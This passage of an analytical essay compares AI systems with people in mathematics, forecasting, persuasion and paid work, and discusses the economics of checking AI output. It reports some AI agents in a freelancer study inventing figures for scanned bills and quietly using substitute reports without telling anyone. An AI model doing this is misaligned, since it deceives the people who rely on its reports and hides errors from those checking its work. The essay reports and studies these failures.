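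So there is very good reason to believe the hypothesis, even though nobody has read the proof. Alpöge chose the approach, and Claude then supplied key steps that he has not yet mastered. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* quotes his warning that his own summary of those parts "might make zero sense". People used to have to follow a proof to check it, so anyone who had checked one also understood it to some degree, but Lean now lets them check a proof without understanding it.

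This separation may not last. A proof that a program finds first can be far longer than necessary, and mathematicians are already trying to turn the code into shorter explanations. If they succeed, people will be able to check a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, even though no person can check this one.

In July, Buzzard told Roytburg that AI could not yet produce a delicate 150-page proof, because language models tend to fill gaps with plausible nonsense. Four months later, Alpöge and Claude had a much longer one. Lean probably explains part of this, since it rejects the nonsense and the model has to try again, but the model still has to find an argument that passes.

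### Results that nobody outside has checked

Many other claims have much weaker support. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. Many have Lean proofs, and the company said the others could contain errors. A manuscript without a Lean proof is only a claim until a specialist has read it. Refereeing all 722 at a week each would take one person about 14 years.

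Sometimes outsiders can't check a result because they don't have all of it. Later in October, OpenAI said that its model had settled part of another Clay problem by proving that the Yang–Mills theory of physics has a sound mathematical basis. The company gave the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists, who want to be convinced that it is correct before they release it. In November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University published 79 pages on a second Navier–Stokes result, this time with no outside force, but they left out a file of numerical data that one key step requires. Both results may be correct, but outside experts can't yet check either of them fully, whereas a student can check the Jacobian conjecture result by hand.

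### Sweeping a thousand problems

A computer can also achieve something new by working on many modest problems at once. The mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems, and well over half were still open early in 2026. By then, AI tools had helped reclassify about 100 of them as solved in a few months. According to reporting quoted by Smith in Asia Times, the tools mostly did this by finding solutions that already existed in the literature. In at least two cases, a language model wrote an original proof with little human help.

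Tao describes this as a different way of doing mathematics. People usually work in small groups on one hard problem for months. An AI can go through a thousand problems, try 20 known techniques on each, and solve the ones that turn out to be easy. He says people would never go through all thousand to find the 12 easiest.

Trying twenty techniques on each of a thousand problems takes 20,000 attempts. A mathematician who spent a day on each attempt would finish in about 80 years, and if 12 attempts succeeded, she would solve one problem every six or seven years. Most of the 12 would be problems that nobody had cared enough about to try. She could have solved any of them quickly if somebody had told her which problem and technique to choose. So the program is only faster on each problem, but the whole sweep, like the search through the historian's library, is impractical for one person.

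Speed does not fully explain this, because few people know all 20 techniques, especially when the techniques come from distant fields. One of Smith's readers, who had studied number theory, gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem. Andrew Wiles did the hard work of proving it, but he relied on Gerhard Frey's observation that a counterexample would produce a very strange elliptic curve, an object from another part of mathematics. Someone who had never heard of elliptic curves would not have noticed this by thinking faster about Fermat's equation. A program that has read about both fields has at least a chance of noticing it, because it has knowledge that a person could gain only through years of study.

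A sweep also produces many failures, and a language model's failed proof may look convincing. If someone had to spend a day finding the mistake in each of the other 19,988 attempts, the 12 successes would hardly be worth it. Lean can reject most of the failures automatically, so sweeping suits mathematics better than history or medicine, where no program can reliably tell a good answer from a merely plausible one.

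Tao was describing what AI could do early in 2026, and neither the Jacobian conjecture nor the Riemann hypothesis was an easy problem that people had overlooked. But OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes began as a kind of sweep, in which the company set its agents to work on all the open Clay problems and several others. When they solved a related problem about fluids without friction, it moved agents from the other Clay problems to Navier–Stokes. Companies announce their successes, but to judge how capable these programs are, we would also need to know how many problems they tried and failed to solve.

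## Can people with tools match the machine?

Some critics argue that it is wrong to compare a program with an unaided person. A mechanical digger outperforms a person with a shovel, but people don't say that diggers have surpassed humanity, because a person operates the digger. People have long owed most of their power to tools and organisation, so the fair comparison is between the program and a group of people who have tools, perhaps including the program itself.

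The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this objection in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They distinguish *capability*, what a system can do, from *power*, the ability to change one's surroundings. People today have much the same bodies and brains as their distant ancestors, but better knowledge and tools let them alter the planet's climate. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that modern people are, in a sense, superintelligent compared with people who had no technology. They expect AI's capabilities to keep growing indefinitely, but they think people can control how much power it gets. Their newsletter of the same name later restated the thesis, saying that a long causal chain lies between more capable AI and its effects on society.

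They also deny that AI is, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people acting with its help. This is nearly true by definition. Let Q(a, x, t) again be the quality that a program a reaches on task x in time t, and let b + a be a person who uses the program. The person can always hand in the program's answer unchanged, so

Q(b + a, x, t) ≥ Q(a, x, t),

provided that handing it in takes no time and the person knows when to leave it alone. But a passenger asleep in the digger also meets this standard. It is more informative to ask whether the left side is clearly larger than the right, in other words whether the person adds anything.

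Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a person adds almost nothing to a chess program. But they think games are misleading, since people lose at chess mainly because they are slow, and most real work doesn't require fast calculation or quick reactions. Where it does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers can build a narrow automatic tool for the fast part while people keep overall control.

### Does intelligence have an optimum?

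François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, put forward a related view in March 2026, in posts that Noah Smith quotes in Noahpinion. Chollet calls intelligence a conversion ratio "with an optimality bound". An engine, for example, can't convert more than 100 per cent of its fuel into motion. If intelligence similarly converts information into understanding, and people are already close to the limit, nothing can be far above them. Chollet compares increasing intelligence to making a ball rounder rather than making a tower taller. He grants that even smart people haven't quite reached the optimum, and that machines have faster processing and unlimited memory, but he thinks people can mostly get those advantages from external tools.

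Even if people draw conclusions from a page almost as well as possible, a program might still far surpass them by drawing conclusions from a million pages. In the same way, an engine that is 90 per cent efficient can become at most a ninth more efficient, but a larger engine with the same efficiency can do a thousand times the work by burning a thousand times the fuel. Chollet's case therefore depends on whether tools let people handle as much information as the machine does. A search engine can find the right page in a second, but the person still has to read it.

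Smith replies that even a large team would have the same trouble. It couldn't use the "cloud laws" that he thinks machines can exploit, because its members would have to understand such a pattern and explain it to one another. In the same essay, he describes the German company Zeiss, which makes mirrors for chipmaking machines so smooth that if one were the size of Germany, its biggest bump would be a millimetre high. Nobody can say exactly how Zeiss makes them, because each employee knows different tricks and often doesn't notice using them.

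The example fits Smith's claim that much useful knowledge is hard to communicate. But it also shows that a team can use such knowledge if each member does their own part. Communication becomes the obstacle when another company wants to learn the team's tricks. Smith thinks a program connected to cameras and sensors throughout a factory could learn them quickly, but his example, a refinery for rare-earth metals, is hypothetical.

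### Irreducible error

Narayanan and Kapoor make a more specific argument than Chollet. They say that many tasks have a high *irreducible error* (mistakes that nobody can avoid because the outcome is partly random) and that people are already close to that limit. They name forecasting and persuasion as two such tasks.

The idea is easiest to see in forecasting. Researchers often grade forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. If an event has a true chance p and the forecaster says f, the average score is

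p(1 − p) + (f − p)².

No forecaster can reduce the first term, and the second is the forecaster's own error. Suppose the chance of rain tomorrow is 70 per cent. A forecaster who says 60 per cent scores 0.22 on average, and one who says 70 per cent, the best possible forecast, scores 0.21. No machine could therefore improve on the first forecaster's average score by more than 0.01.

However, the probability p depends on what the forecaster can find out. Whether a minister will resign this month may be a toss-up to newspaper readers even if the minister has already decided. A program that reads every court filing may be able to reduce errors that someone who reads three newspapers cannot.

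Daniel Reeves, a co-author of a 2010 study of prediction markets, thinks forecasts can't get much better. In AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, he compares most predictions to predicting next month's weather and expects AI to become slightly superhuman at forecasting at most. In his study, prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, beat simple statistical models by only 3 per cent for sports and 6 per cent for film takings.

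Scott Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* that sports leagues work hard to keep their games unpredictable. Always saying 50 per cent gets a Brier score of 0.25. The markets improved on this by about 0.04 in sports, whereas the professionals at the forecasting platform Metaculus, who mostly answer geopolitical questions, improved on it by 0.13. Politics is evidently easier to predict than Reeves's sports data suggest.

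Alexander puts the odds at about 70 to 30 that AI will go far beyond the best people. His estimates of the limit, which he admits are rough, assume that AI will bring gains as large as earlier advances did. By these estimates, if a market stood at 50 per cent for an event that was going to happen, the best possible AI would forecast between 54 and 62 per cent on average. That would still be far from certain, but it would be valuable to anyone who bets or plans.

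### Have programs overtaken the best forecasters?

In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans worked in teams with simple automated tools. Programs were behind at the time. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that in October 2025 OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.101, against 0.081 for superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of prediction. In February 2026 Metaculus (2026) reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead and projected that AI might pass them by mid-2027.

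The gap then closed quickly. In the Metaculus Cup, people and programs forecast the answers to about fifty questions each season, such as who will win Nepal's elections. People took the first two places in spring 2026, and a bot from the startup Preseen came third. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that forecasters on Metaculus gave a bot a 15 per cent chance of winning the summer round. A bot won that round on 5 September, and other AIs came second and fifth in a field of hundreds, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

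One tournament is weak evidence, because luck matters a lot over fifty questions. Preseen's bot came third in the spring but was about 40th partway through the summer. If the fifty leading contestants were equally good and ten of them were bots, a bot would win one time in five, and the chance of bots taking at least three of the top five places would be about 5 per cent. If twenty were bots, the chance of them taking at least three of those places would be 31 per cent. So the result suggests that the best bots are at least as good as the best individuals, but not that they are far ahead.

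The people in the Cup competed as individuals, but some of them probably used AI. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with Preseen writes that the top human forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their own analysis. The forecaster thinks AI's main advantage is speed and capacity. In half an hour it can do research that would take the forecaster a week, and for one question Preseen's bot read election results in Amharic from Ethiopian documents. This counts against the view that speed matters only in games. People use judgement partly because a full analysis would take too long, and a program can do one.

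Another test, ForecastBench, compares AI with superforecasters directly. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs it, announced in July that several models were now statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human scores come from July 2024. The superforecasters worked largely alone at that time and hardly updated their forecasts, though they normally discuss and revise them. Experiments have found that teams do better than individuals.

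The human scores are old, but two years is a short time for people to improve. The lack of teamwork is a more serious problem, because Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was particularly about teams. Some programs may also have gained their accuracy by copying human forecasts. When GPT-4.5 could see prediction-market prices, its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with them, as we would expect if it mostly copied them. And when the Financial Times tested an AI system on US interest-rate decisions, the system only matched the market, which superforecasters have consistently beaten, according to Good Judgment.

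A proper contest would set AI against a team of superforecasters who can use whatever tools they like. Good Judgment's *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* says the company has invited the leading AI companies to hold one and has received no response. Until somebody does, the prediction about teams stands, although it looks much less safe than it did in 2025. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of the essay, describes the essay's predictions as already falsified or soon to be, which is premature for this one.

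A definition of "meaningfully" would also help. Narayanan and Kapoor admit they don't know how much to allow for minor human weaknesses, such as stating probabilities that are too high or too low. If AI moves the market from 50 to 54 per cent, both sides could claim to have been right. Alexander calls forecasting a great test case and expects a decisive answer within two years. He thinks that if AI levels off near the level of the best human forecasters, Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about other skills too.

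These contests also use questions that suit the format. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander writes that AI now equals or beats the best people on ordinary questions, but that programs from about a year earlier did much worse on conditional ones, such as how a change of government would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Politicians need answers to conditional questions when choosing a policy.

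### Can experts still out-argue a program?

The evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor is stronger for persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested how well humans and AIs could persuade a total of 6,923 people. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI, without being told which, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

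The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved people's ratings compared with the control group, and how much further the AI moved them.

| Human persuaders | Shift (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

These debaters are a far better human baseline than the hurried crowdworkers behind SuperGLUE. All 56 had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the proposals, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. None of the individual debaters, online workers or tournament winners clearly beat the AI's average.

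Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. After this coaching, the debaters' shift rose to 9.7 points, an improvement that could have been due to chance and still left them 4.1 points behind the AI in the same experiment. When the researchers instead made the AI write messages as short and as slow as a debater's, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

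The AI won mainly through speed. It wrote 294 words in under a second, while a debater wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. At that pace, a debater would need almost nine minutes to write a message as long as the AI's, and few strangers would wait. The AI made about 37 factual claims per conversation at full speed and 12 when slowed down, and the number of claims predicted how persuasive a conversation was. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, which is a good reason not to use persuasiveness as a measure of reasoning.

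The human persuaders had neither teams nor tools during the conversations. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep out text written by AI, and people couldn't type while waiting for a reply. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that these rules may have slowed people down. A real campaigner could paste from a file of prepared paragraphs. With such a file, a debater could probably match the AI's volume, though perhaps not how closely it answered what the other person had just written. If the debater only passed on replies written by an AI tool, the AI would be doing the persuading.

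In the last experiment, the AI and 18 canvassers asked people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. They increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that people are close to the limit of persuasion, at least when strangers argue by text. They also undermine the claim that speed matters only in a few special tasks. But Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was narrower, that AI would not clearly outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own self-interest. They had already dismissed an earlier test in which people donated a £20 bonus to charity, because people often donate willingly. The same objection applies to donating part of a £1 bonus.

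The narrower prediction is therefore untested, and it will be hard to test because no ethics committee would let researchers try to persuade people to ruin themselves. The effects also faded. Five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. About four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation.

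In May, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) answered another critic, the journalist Derek Thompson, in *AI as Normal Technology*. But that essay is about how governments should respond to dangerous uses of AI, and it came out before the persuasion results and the September tournament. They don't seem to have replied to the forecasting results since.

### How long does a person add anything?

In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, Good Judgment says the best answer is superforecasters plus AI. Chess players once said much the same about grandmasters and engines. In 2005, eight years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, an online tournament allowed any combination of people and computers. Two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won it, ahead of grandmasters who also had engines. The amateurs were good at getting the engines to examine the right positions and at comparing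 the results. Twenty years later, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that a person in such a team "can hardly do better than simply deferring to AI".

Chess engines had improved a great deal in the meantime. According to Alexander, when a computer first beat the champion, a one-pawn head start would have been enough to give people the advantage again. Now they need about 2.4 pawns. The best human play is therefore far from the best possible play, even though chess players have had centuries to improve it.

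A person who is less accurate than a program can still improve its results, but only if they can tell when the program is wrong. Suppose a program answers 98 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly, a person answers 90 per cent correctly, and their mistakes are independent. In 1,000 questions they will disagree about 116 times, and the person will be right in only 18 of these cases. Overruling the program every time they disagree would lower accuracy from 98 to 90 per cent. To help, the person must recognise many of the 18 cases while rarely overruling the program in the other 98, and this gets harder as the program improves.

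Forecasters have an advantage over chess players here. A player has to choose one move or the other, but a forecaster can average two probabilities. Suppose an AI's forecasts are typically 10 percentage points away from the best possible forecast and a person's are 15 points away. If their errors are independent and neither leans consistently in one direction, the best weighted average has a typical error of

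(10 × 15)/√(10² + 15²) ≈ 8.3 points.

Averaging in the person's weaker forecast makes the result more accurate than the AI's forecast alone. If the AI's typical error falls to 5 points, averaging can still reduce it to 4.7, but if it falls to 1, the person makes almost no difference. The benefit also depends on the person making a forecast before seeing the AI's. Otherwise, the two will tend to make the same mistakes, and averaging may not help.

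## When is software better than a worker?

Employers usually need work that is good enough, on time and reasonably priced rather than the best possible work, so it can make sense to use software for a task that a person would do better. *Where AI Provides Value* (2025), by the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, describes four advantages that software can have over even the most skilled people: speed, scale, scope and sophistication.

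Their example of speed is restoring blurred or noisy images. A person with the right tools and enough time can fill in the fine details of a single image, but not of a whole video. A two-hour film has 172,800 frames, and a restorer who spent ten minutes on each would need more than 14 years of full-time work.

Scale means doing in millions of places at once what a person can do well in one. A human marketer can predict what kind of people will respond to an advertisement. Programs make such predictions for every product, website and internet user, and advertisers use these predictions to bid for space on web pages thousands of times a second.

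Scope is the range of things a single program can do. A chatbot can discuss any topic, write code in any programming language and compose a poem in any style. Specialists may do each of these better, but no one person could match the chatbot across all of them. Scope is most useful to someone who needs small amounts of many kinds of work. A shop owner who wants an hour each of translation, bookkeeping and web design may prefer three passable results from a chatbot to the trouble of finding and briefing three specialists.

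Sophistication means taking into account more factors than a person can track. Schneier and Sanders give chess programs and AlphaFold as examples. AlphaFold's second version relies on a network of 93 million adjustable numbers and has no laws of physics built into it.

Of the four advantages, only sophistication requires the program to produce a better result than a person would. For the others, the software can be "merely good and fast, or adequate and scalable". The advantages can also conflict, because a company with a fixed amount of computing power usually has to choose between running a sophisticated program and running a simpler one in more places.

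Software's advantage over a worker is useful only where it removes a bottleneck. Schneier and Sanders think this is why people are annoyed when their phones suggest replies to texts. Writing a short message was never slow or difficult, and a suggested reply is less sincere. Many customer-service chatbots fail for a similar reason. Companies like them because they can serve any number of customers, but customers often find that the bot makes it harder to get help. Such a bot eases the company's staff shortage without giving customers the answers they need, so a company that counts only its own costs may consider it a success.

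### What does an acceptable piece of work cost?

The price of one attempt is a poor guide to the price of a finished piece of work. Let c be the cost of producing one attempt, v the cost of checking it, and p the acceptance rate, which is the share of attempts that pass the check. An employer who keeps trying until an attempt passes will need 1/p attempts on average and pay c + v for each, so

cost per accepted piece = (c + v)/p.

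Suppose a person charges $50 for a short report, and 90 per cent of their reports are acceptable. Software produces a report for $1, but only 40 per cent are acceptable. If checking each report costs $10, an accepted report costs (50 + 10)/0.9 = $66.67 from the person and (1 + 10)/0.4 = $27.50 from the software. The software costs less than half as much per accepted report, even though it is much worse at the task.

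The person becomes cheaper than the software when a check costs more than about $38, because the software needs 2.5 checks for each accepted report and the person needs only 1.1. At $60 per check, an accepted report costs about $122 from the person and $152.50 from the software.

Making the software free would raise the break-even cost of a check only from about $38 to $40. Raising its acceptance rate from 40 to 60 per cent would raise the break-even cost to $97. When work is expensive to check, the software's acceptance rate should therefore matter much more to an employer than its price.

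*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler version of this formula, which divides the cost of an attempt by its success rate and leaves out checking. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's comparison of its models with professionals on office tasks, includes the cost of an expert's review. GPT-5 was 474 times cheaper than the expert before review, but only 1.63 times cheaper with review and repeated attempts. The second figure is slightly unfair to the model, because it includes no cost for reviewing the expert's own work.

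The formula assumes that the same person or program redoes rejected work, and that each new attempt has the same chance of passing. Software often violates the second assumption by repeatedly failing at the same tasks. Suppose a program can never do half of the reports but gets 80 per cent of the others right. Its acceptance rate is still 40 per cent, but retrying will never produce acceptable versions of the reports it can't do.

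The employer can give the report to a person if the software fails. If each check costs $10, one attempt by the software costs $11, and 60 per cent of the time the employer then pays $66.70 for the person's version. The average cost is $51, which is still cheaper than using the person from the start. A second attempt by the software isn't worthwhile, because it would cost $11 and save about $9 on average. After one failure, the report is probably one that the software can't do, so the chance of success falls to 13 per cent.

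### What if the checks miss errors?

The formula also holds only if the checks catch every error. If they let through one bad report in ten, the software seems even cheaper, at about $24 for each report that passes, because the checker rejects fewer reports. But 13 per cent of the software's reports that pass are faulty, compared with 1 per cent of the person's. The software saves about $42 a report and adds about 12 percentage points to the risk of an error. It is therefore worth using only if a missed error costs less than about $350, which may be true of a typing mistake in an internal memo but is certainly not true of a wrong dose in a patient's notes.

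Solomon Lijo (2026), an independent researcher, proposes in *Counting the Bandages* that studies of AI at work report this break-even cost. He imagines two analysts who receive the same AI draft of a brief that would take 90 minutes to write by hand. One checks the figures, corrects two and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft and finishes in six. The second analyst spent 28 fewer minutes on the brief, but someone will have to deal with the two wrong figures later.

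People can stop checking the software's work once errors are rare enough. Suppose an error takes five minutes to find on average and ten minutes to repair, but wastes 600 minutes if the checker misses it. If q is the share of drafts with an error, the first minute of checking has a chance of about q/5 of finding one, which would save 590 minutes. Checking is then worthwhile only while q is above 5/590, or about 0.85 per cent. But the employer has to know that the software is this reliable before it can safely stop checking. According to Lijo, being 95 per cent confident of it would take 352 checked drafts in a row without an error, all from the same kind of work.

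Software can do some of the checking, but it needs an accurate estimate of how often the work is wrong. Lijo gave an AI reviewer financial briefs drafted by another AI and put a wrong figure in 30 per cent of them. When he told the reviewer the true error rate, no wrong figure got through. When he told it the rate was 3 per cent, it usually checked nothing, and 22.5 per cent of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. The reviewer could find the errors, since it corrected the figure whenever it looked up a line that exposed the mistake. The experiment was small and used one reviewer model, but it suggests that giving a capable checker false information about the drafter's reliability can undo the benefit of using it.

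Human checkers also have too little incentive to check, because they do the work while their employer bears much of the loss from errors they miss. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who can do a task personally, give it to AI and check the result, or give it to AI without checking. Skipping the check may be best for the worker even when the employer would have been better off without the AI. Two workers who differ only slightly in how well they can check may also choose differently, so that one becomes more valuable to the employer and the other less. This can happen even if the workers are neither irrational nor lazy.

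*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that companies will be increasingly tempted to skip checking software's work. Cheaper computing keeps lowering the cost of producing work, but checking longer and more complicated work requires scarce experts, and mistakes may take a long time to show up. Companies may then use the work unchecked because checking it would cost more than they save.

### Why a fast step need not make a fast job

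A job also contains tasks that the software doesn't touch. Let f be the share of the working time that goes to the part the software speeds up, and let k be how many times faster that part becomes. If everything else takes as long as before, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1/((1 − f) + f/k).

The part of a job that software doesn't speed up limits how much faster the whole job can get, a principle computer scientists call Amdahl's law. Suppose a consultant's project takes 40 hours, of which 24 go to analysis and writing and 16 to interviews and meetings. Software that does the analysis and writing twenty times as fast reduces the 24 hours to 1.2, so the project takes 17.2 hours and is about 2.3 times as fast. Even if the analysis and writing took no time, the project would still take 16 hours, so software can't make it more than 2.5 times as fast without changing the interviews and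 meetings.

The limit on the overall speedup is much lower when the faster step is a small part of the job. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), which is about AI in chip design, gives the example of a step that takes 20 per cent of a project's time. Making that step twenty times as fast makes the whole project only 1.235 times as fast. Even if the step took no time, the project would be only 1.25 times as fast.

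Greater intelligence may not help with the slow part either. *Intermediate Superintelligence* points out that a worker on an assembly line can't go faster than the line, and a customer-support agent can't hold a conversation faster than the customer. A crane can lift only so fast, however skilled its operator is. Checking is often another slow part. From the times in GDPval, Lijo calculates that expert review alone would limit the speedup from GPT-5 to about 3.6 times.

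Amdahl's law applies to a fixed job whose steps follow one another, and employers can sometimes change both conditions. They can let the software prepare one project while the consultant is in meetings about another. They can also use the software to do more work in the same time, an option that *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) attributes to Gustafson's law. A consultant who used to prepare one budget for a client could now prepare twenty, though the client may not want more than one.

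### Can a person keep a job beside a better machine?

Even if software eventually becomes better and faster than people at every task, employers might still pay people to work. Someone has an *absolute advantage* at a task if they do it better than somebody else, and a *comparative advantage* if they give up less other work to do it. Even software with an absolute advantage at every task can't have a comparative advantage at all of them.

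Consider a firm with one machine and one employee. Each can write reports or answer letters.

| | Reports per hour | Letters per hour | Reports given up for each letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 10 | 100 | 0.1 |
| Person | 1 | 20 | 0.05 |

The machine is ten times as fast as the person at writing reports and five times as fast at answering letters. The firm has to answer 160 letters in an eight-hour day. If the machine answers them in 1.6 hours, it can write 64 reports in the rest of the day while the person writes eight, for a total of 72. If the person spends the day answering the letters, the machine can write 80 reports. The firm gets eight more reports by giving the letters to the person, even though the machine answers them faster.

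Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, applies this reasoning to AI. He describes a venture capitalist who types faster than his secretary but still employs the secretary, because an hour of making deals is worth more than an hour of typing. For AI, the scarce resource is computing power. In one of Smith's examples, the computing power an AI needs to see a patient for an hour is worth $1,000 when used that way and $2,000 when used for electrical engineering. A human doctor's hour with the patient is worth $200. The AI is the better doctor, but using it for the appointment would mean giving up $2,000 of engineering, so it makes sense for the human doctor to see the patient.

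This works only if something limits the number of machines without also limiting people. The venture capitalist needs a secretary because there is only one of him. If he could copy himself for a few dollars, he would have a copy do the typing.

### What if the machines are cheap and plentiful?

In the firm's example, the person who answers the letters frees the machine for 1.6 hours a day, so the firm will pay the person at most what 1.6 hours of machine time costs. If the firm can rent another machine for $200 an hour, the person could earn up to $320 a day. If it can rent one for $1 an hour, the person could earn at most $1.60 a day. The person's comparative advantage is the same in both cases, but only the $320 is enough to live on.

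In reply to people who expect computing to become extremely cheap, Smith argues that more AI would make society richer and so increase demand for what AI produces, which would keep computing too valuable for its least productive uses. He is right that its price need not fall to zero. But if companies can build more machines cheaply, competition will push the price of machine time towards the cost of providing it, and nobody will pay a person more than a machine would cost for the same work. His optimism therefore depends on computing staying expensive. He gives some reason to expect this, since the cost of a chip factory has tended to double every four years.

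Even then, people could suffer if AI used too much of something they also need. Horses had a comparative advantage at pulling things, but after the motor vehicle arrived, the city land for their stables and the time people spent looking after them became more valuable for other purposes. Smith thinks something similar could happen to people if AI's owners bid up the price of energy. When he republished the essay in 2026, he emphasised that he had called well-paid jobs possible, not certain, and recommended limiting how much land and energy data centres can use.

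Steve Newman replied to the original essay in *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies In a World of Strong AI*, arguing that the theory relies on simplifying assumptions that fail in conditions very different from today's. Matthew Barnett made a more detailed case in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025). By AGI, or artificial general intelligence, he means AI that can replace human workers in every task, including physical ones. He starts with a standard model of an economy's output,

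Y = A × L^a × K^b,

where L is the amount of labour, K is capital such as factories and roads, and A is the level of technology. In a competitive market, the wage equals the extra output from one more worker, which is a × A × L^(a−1) × K^b. Since a is less than 1, wages fall as labour increases, if nothing else changes. With a = 0.6, for example, ten times as much labour would reduce wages to about 40 per cent of their earlier level. AI that could do any job would add to L just as more workers would.

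AI could also help build factories and improve technology. In this example, technology that was 2.5 times as productive would fully restore wages. Barnett thinks such gains could keep wages high for many years, even after companies use AGI widely. In the long run, however, he expects technological progress to slow while land and energy remain scarce. In the past, wages could not stay below what people needed to survive, because workers would starve and labour would become scarce again. Machines remove this limit, since they can keep working for little more than the cost of their energy. He guesses there is a one-in-three chance of wages falling below subsistence level within 20 years, and a two-in-three chance within 100.

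These numbers are guesses, but Barnett is right that comparative advantage can't rule out such an outcome. *Why I'm worried about job loss* similarly notes that comparative advantage doesn't predict wages, the number of jobs or who receives the gains. Smith accepts that the outcome is possible and disagrees with Barnett mainly about how scarce machine time will remain and whether governments would step in.

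People may also keep some jobs because customers want a person to do them. *On comparative advantage and AGI* mentions entertainment, professional sport and companionship. Magnus Carlsen can still make a living from chess, although a free program plays it far better. But people still keep horses because they enjoy them, and there are far fewer horses than before the car. There may likewise be far fewer of these jobs than people who need work.

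## How do today's programs compare with people on whole pieces of work?

The number of people an employer can replace with software depends largely on how often the software's finished work is acceptable. Researchers have begun to measure this by giving people and AI agents the same realistic work, and their results differ widely. In a 2025 test on office tasks, experts preferred the work of OpenAI's GPT-5 to a professional's in 39 per cent of comparisons. In a test based on freelance projects, the same model produced acceptable work less than 2 per cent of the time.

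### Sixteen tasks for freelancers and agents

In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), Wang, Shao and colleagues measured speed, cost and quality separately. They recorded 48 freelancers and four agents working on 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. Three freelancers with relevant experience did each task, using whatever software they liked. The agents were ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and two versions of OpenHands running on different language models. A program checked each result at several stages.

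On tasks that both the agents and the freelancers completed successfully, the agents took 88.3 per cent less time. The freelancers charged an average of $24.79 a task, while OpenHands cost $0.94 or $2.39, depending on the model. But the agents' success rates were 32.5 to 49.5 per cent lower than the freelancers', and the OpenHands costs exclude checking the work and redoing failed tasks.

Checking would have taken a lot of work, because some of the failures looked like successes. One agent could not read the numbers on scanned bills, so it made up plausible ones and put them in a spreadsheet without telling anyone. Another had trouble reading the company reports it was given, so it used reports it found on the web instead. A checker can't spot invented figures from the spreadsheet alone and has to go back to the bills, which is most of the original job.

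The freelancers also did useful things nobody had asked for. Two of the three who designed a company's web page made it work on phones and tablets, while every agent's page suited only a laptop. Extras like this don't count towards the score in a test that checks only whether the work meets the instructions.

About a quarter of the freelancers' recordings showed them using AI tools. Those who used AI for particular steps worked 24.3 per cent faster than those without it, while those who had it do the whole task were 17.7 per cent slower, partly because they had to check and correct the result. The slowdown is plausible but rests on only about three people, since about 12 of the 48 freelancers used AI and three quarters of those used it only for particular steps. The slower workers may also have known less about the task to begin with.

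Kulveit and colleagues cite an experiment on creative work that supports the same conclusion. Non-experts did better when a language model commented on their drafts, but experts did worse when the model wrote the draft, because they stayed too close to what it had written.

Splitting a task between a person and a program can work better than giving all of it to either one. Manus failed one data analysis task because it got stuck looking for the right files. When a person collected the files first, Manus completed the analysis correctly, and the job took 68.7 per cent less time than it took a person alone.

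### Would a client accept it?

That study tested only 16 tasks, with agents that are now old. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collects 240 larger projects, most of them past work by freelancers on Upwork. They include 3D models, floor plans, animated advertisements, sound editing and data analysis. The average project had taken a person 28.9 hours and cost $633, though half took less than 11.5 hours and half cost less than $200.

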